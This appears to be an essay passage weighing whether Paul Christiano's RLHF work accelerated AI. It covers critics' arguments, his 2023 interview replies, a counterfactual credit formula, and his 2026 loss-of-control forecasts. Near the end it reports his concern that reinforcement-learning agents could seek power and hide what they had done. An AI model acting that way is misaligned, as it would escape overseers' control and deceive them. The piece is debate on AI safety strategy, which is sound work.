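Nielsen was less torn by 2025, when he wrote in *ASI existential risk* that RLHF had played a crucial role in ChatGPT's launch and that ChatGPT had helped start a "furious race" to superintelligence (Nielsen, 2025). He believed that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong. He reasoned that even a perfectly controlled superintelligence would give people the means to do terrible damage, for example by designing a virus. Other developers could use the same techniques to build less restricted versions.

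He called alignment a form of "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers want well-behaved products, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against engineered viruses. This weakens his claim about acceleration, at least for individual researchers. If companies want alignment work for commercial reasons, they would have hired someone else to do it, and Christiano's absence would have slowed them only a little. The stronger complaint is that Christiano could have spent those years on something that companies would never fund.

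### What Christiano said in October 2023

Nine months after the essay, Patel put the acceleration argument to Christiano in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said ChatGPT had brought billions of dollars and a lot of talent into AI, and asked whether RLHF had been worth it.

Christiano agreed that faster AI development is bad on balance. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done net harm too, but he was less sure of this because it had also pushed governments to prepare. He thought that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 or its successor would probably have drawn similar publicity, with less time between that publicity and an AI system that could kill everyone.

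He also expected that if AI development slowed by a year, companies would later make up half of that time, or maybe two thirds, because the easy improvements would still be available. The lasting delay would therefore be four to six months. If the same is true in reverse, a week that RLHF gained early on would shrink to about two to four days.

Even so, he judged alignment work worthwhile because he thought it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by anything like a year. He accepted that it has other downsides. For instance, obedient AI systems could replace the large numbers of people dictators currently depend on to carry out their orders. But he thought it would be "crazy" for people who fear AI to remove alignment before computing power or more capable models.

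He argued that alignment research that speeds up AI could do more harm than good only if people were also using the lost time for something else, such as passing laws or building institutions. If the only harm were less time for alignment research, the research would always be worth doing. By October 2023 people were using the time in these other ways, and he thought a pause would do far more good than it would have done two years earlier. On this reasoning, speeding up AI was worse in 2023 than in 2018, so his early work on RLHF is easier to defend than the same work would be if done later.

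Near the end of the interview, Patel asked how to choose theoretical problems that will matter in practice. Christiano said RLHF was a poor example because he had expected someone to develop it eventually, so his work on it "was mostly a case of acceleration". He was referring here to speeding up RLHF itself, although out of context the quote sounds like the admission that critics wanted.

### Credit, blame and inevitability

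A simple formula shows why credit and blame shrink together if RLHF was coming anyway:

net effect = months by which RLHF came early × (benefit per month − harm per month)

If someone else would have developed RLHF in the same month, the work didn't make it arrive any earlier, and the net effect is zero. If RLHF came five years early, both the benefit and the harm are large. The fact that others would eventually have developed it changes the size of the effect but can't turn a harmful contribution into a good one. So people who call RLHF a foundational safety achievement can't dismiss its harms by saying that somebody else would have developed it.

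One commenter argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if RLHF was inevitable, and had done harm by advancing AI if it wasn't. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner or in a different way, and that even if his work had done harm, one would still have to compare the harm with the benefits.

The benefits and harms of RLHF didn't have to arrive together. Suppose that without OpenAI's safety team, companies would have developed RLHF in mid-2023, when they needed it for products. Researchers would have had six fewer years to study it, but the public would have got its chatbot only about seven months later. In that case, the team's work brought the benefits forward by much more than the harms, and the formula is too simple because it uses the same number of months for both.

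The six-year head start was less useful than Christiano had hoped in 2017 because, by his own account, the follow-up methods mostly didn't work until models were much larger. Researchers still benefited from learning that the basic method was affordable and how it goes wrong.

His point about doing things differently helps his case less. He thought it was good to push companies away from a collection of improvised fixes and towards a clean, flexible method, where developers can change what the reward model rewards. But Habryka thought this flexibility was what made RLHF valuable to companies, so it adds to both the benefit and the harm.

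*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the London AI safety company Conjecture, quotes Christiano's essay as an example of a "dangerous argument" that advancing AI doesn't matter much if others will soon do the same. The argument is certainly risky when several groups use it at once. Suppose two laboratories would each develop a method if the other didn't. Each can excuse itself because it makes no difference alone, even though together they are entirely responsible for the method's development.

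Individual counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined two co-founders who would never have started their company without each other. Each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company, so together they get 200% of the credit. For this reason, Christiano's estimate of a few days doesn't establish how much safety researchers as a group sped things up. His second argument, that RLHF wasn't much better than the alternatives, doesn't depend on what anyone else would have done.

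### Shorter forecasts in 2026

Christiano has become much more worried since then. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (September 2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He gave two main reasons. AI might soon automate AI research, and developers train their agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. The second worry applies equally to RLHF and to training on rewards that a program can check. He didn't single out RLHF or revisit how far it had sped up AI.

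In November he told Patel that the risk for the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, and he wanted them to pause improvements to their algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft.

Christiano hasn't taken back the 2023 essay in these statements, but his new forecasts change how much a few weeks might matter. In October 2023 he gave world-changing AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Two weeks mattered little with decades to prepare, but if superintelligence may be only a year away, they are about 4% of the remaining time. They may also be the most valuable part, because he expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were close to dangerous. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT would be 15% to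 31% of that year, and the few days Christiano attributed to himself would be about 1%.
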